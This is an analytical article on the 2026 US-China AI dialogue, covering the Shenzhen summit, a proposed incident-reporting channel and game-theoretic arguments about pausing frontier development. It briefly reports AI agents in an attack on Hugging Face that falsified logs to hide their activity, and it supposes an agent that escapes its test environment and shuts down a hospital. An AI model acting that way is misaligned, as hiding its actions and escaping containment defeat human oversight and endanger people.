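| **Name of the dialogue** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Its purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |
| **Terminology** | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight agreed points |

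The disagreement over the name could become a problem. Mint quoted China's Foreign Ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry went on using its own. Washington now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use it for systems that don't exist yet. A treaty restricting "super intelligence" could therefore cover nearly all AI or no existing system, depending on the reader's definition.

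The Chinese list also mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent explained the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. In his prepared remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between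 the two countries.

None of the commitments reported from the speech would slow AI development in either country, and tests before release come too late to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese ministry's account, but describes no specific safety mechanism.

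Washington made the more specific claim. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

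His wording leaves a good deal undefined. The first half covers *any* military decision, but the second covers only *major* actions. An officer who approves a list of targets in three seconds is "involved" but hardly in control. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was much narrower and much clearer.

The understanding would also be hard to check, because a drone that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that a person is steering, and a software update could turn one into the other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

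Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with the AI race and that the United States "must stay ahead" in that race. Less than two months earlier, his cabinet colleague Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

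It is unclear whether the round of the dialogue due by November took place. VOA expected it around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. The reports describe a conversation between the two leaders but do not establish whether officials met separately. If that conversation was the round, the discussion of AI was short, because the leaders also covered trade, Taiwan, drugs and Iran in the same hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

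### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent from a Californian laboratory escaped its test environment and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Beijing might conclude that the United States had attacked China. Tsinghua CISS warns that rival powers could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. An incident channel would let Washington explain what had happened before Beijing decided how to respond.

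From what experts told VOA, the process might look like this:

1. The developer reports the incident to its own government.
2. Technical staff there decide whether it is serious enough to pass on.
3. They alert their counterparts in the other country.
4. If the incident affects something like nuclear command systems, the message quickly goes up to both leaders.

The two governments have not publicly defined what would trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke into a Chinese company's network without causing damage would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents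 during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, which raise different questions about who is to blame.

It is also unclear who would send the reports. Triolo thought the staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The most sensitive question is probably what the reports would contain. A useful warning might have to describe what the system can do and how it escaped, which would give a rival information about the laboratory's best model and its weakest defences.

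Each government also needs its own reporting rules, because it can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. But companies can be slow to discover what happened. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and OpenAI says it realized only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they had probably carried it out. An official in Washington would have had nothing to report during the attack.

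Existing laws only partly fill this gap. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the reports go to state or local authorities, which don't conduct diplomacy with China. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it designed those rules for breaches and network failures, and they may not cover a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

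Even a prompt warning might not convince anyone, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects Washington to offer an assurance without evidence 90 percent of the time after an accident and 70 percent of the time after an attack. Receiving that assurance should raise Beijing's belief in an accident from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

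A message that helped Beijing stop the agents, such as a list of the accounts and servers they were using, would be much more persuasive. If there were an 80 percent chance that Washington would send such a message after an accident, but only a 10 percent chance after an attack, Beijing's belief that it was an accident should rise to 89 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides should agree in advance on what a warning will contain. A rule allowing only vague notices would protect more secrets but prevent fewer misunderstandings.

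The channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had a telephone link for such moments. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

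During a pause, the channel would be least reliable when it was most needed, after an accident in a secret project. Reporting the accident would reveal that the government had broken the pause, so it would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The channel could still help with false alarms, because an honest government could use it to quickly explain a suspicious reading from a data centre.

### Official positions on slowing down

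At APEC, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. After the summit he was open to "reasonable" rules, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These positions are compatible if he would accept modest rules agreed with Beijing but none from an international body. A pause in frontier development would be very hard to reconcile with either position, because AI companies' value depends largely on the systems they are expected to build next.

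Xi has spoken more warmly about safeguards. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards. At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. On 28 September, Guo said China wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

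However, a government can pursue human control without slowing its AI development. Xi told Trump that economic competition should be a healthy race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, rather than one with winners and losers. That is friendlier than Trump's "whoever wins SI wins", but it doesn't suggest that either side should slow down.

In these official statements, China neither accepts nor rejects proposals to slow development. The hostile response to Amodei's essay came from the Global Times, which does not issue government policy. Beijing may want to keep the option open, or may see no reason to discuss a slowdown that Washington has already refused.

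Neither leader offered in any of these statements to slow down if the other did. Such an offer would not commit either government to slowing down alone, and it would provide some evidence that the two were in an assurance game.

### How far the record is from a pause

The dialogue and the channel can change what each government believes about the other, but they barely change the payoffs. If Washington and Beijing are in an assurance game and almost trust each other enough to show restraint, better information could be enough for them to do so, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

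The exchange of testing methods is the part most likely to affect the payoffs, and it could do so in an awkward way. Take the version of Gan's example where the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whether one country races or both do. That was an assurance game, with C at 2.5 and T at 2.2. Suppose shared safety methods cut every risk in the example by a quarter:

- C = 0.925 × 3 − 0.2 ≈ 2.6
- T = 0.7 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.7
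- R = 0.7 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.3
- S = 0.7 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.5

A race is now less bad for both countries, at 1.3 instead of 1.0, but a breakout has become more attractive than mutual restraint, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Safer development therefore does not automatically make restraint easier to agree on. This isn't a good argument against sharing safety methods, since the two countries may well race anyway and it is better that they do so carefully.

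None of the agreed steps limits how capable either country's AI may become or sets a penalty for breaking a promise. They also give neither government the right to count the other's chips, enter its data centres or examine its training records. If China concealed an AI accident, Washington would have no agreed way to discover it or respond to it.

### First steps, or close to the limit?

People who favour small steps would reply that this is the wrong standard for the first year of renewed talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a process of at least one to two years. The process would include technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse. Measures on loss of control might come later, but each country would first need institutions that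 can evaluate AI systems, define risk thresholds and have enough authority to keep commitments.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest dialogue in which the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating an arms-control deal or discussing export controls or open models. Citing the stalled meeting in Geneva, they also recommend that delegations pair senior officials with technical experts. These recommendations would make the talks easier to sustain. But chips and open models are central to any pause, so a dialogue that excluded them could meet its goals without bringing a pause much closer.

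One argument for patience is that unofficial dialogues let experts try out ideas before governments commit themselves. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The two governments have adopted nothing so specific. In October 2025, participants in an unofficial dialogue recorded by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) agreed that AI poses systemic risks "that no single country can address alone". A year later, Bessent gave the National Committee his speech on the official dialogue.

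In China, too, experts called for cooperation before the leaders agreed to a dialogue. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for the official talks to resume. In February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The two leaders agreed to a dialogue in May. The experts may have helped, but the timing fits equally well with Carnegie's explanation that new models had made cyberattacks an urgent concern.

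Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. The Geneva talks support his view, since they also began with an agreement between leaders and a constructive meeting. So does Washington's decision to tighten its chip controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. McGuire still saw value in the dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks and build some confidence.

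The Cold War offers some support for each view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later. But the hotline did not lead to the treaty. Both agreements followed the scare of the Cuban missile crisis, and each country could already detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders.

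So far, the evidence supports McGuire on restraint and the optimists on communication. Between May and September 2026, the two governments went from agreeing to talk to agreeing to warn each other of accidents, but neither moved towards limiting development. More statements from leaders would do little to settle the question. Named staff, a written definition of an incident and mandatory reporting by companies would show that the governments were building a working channel for these warnings. An even stronger sign would be one government using it to report an embarrassing accident that the other would not have discovered itself.
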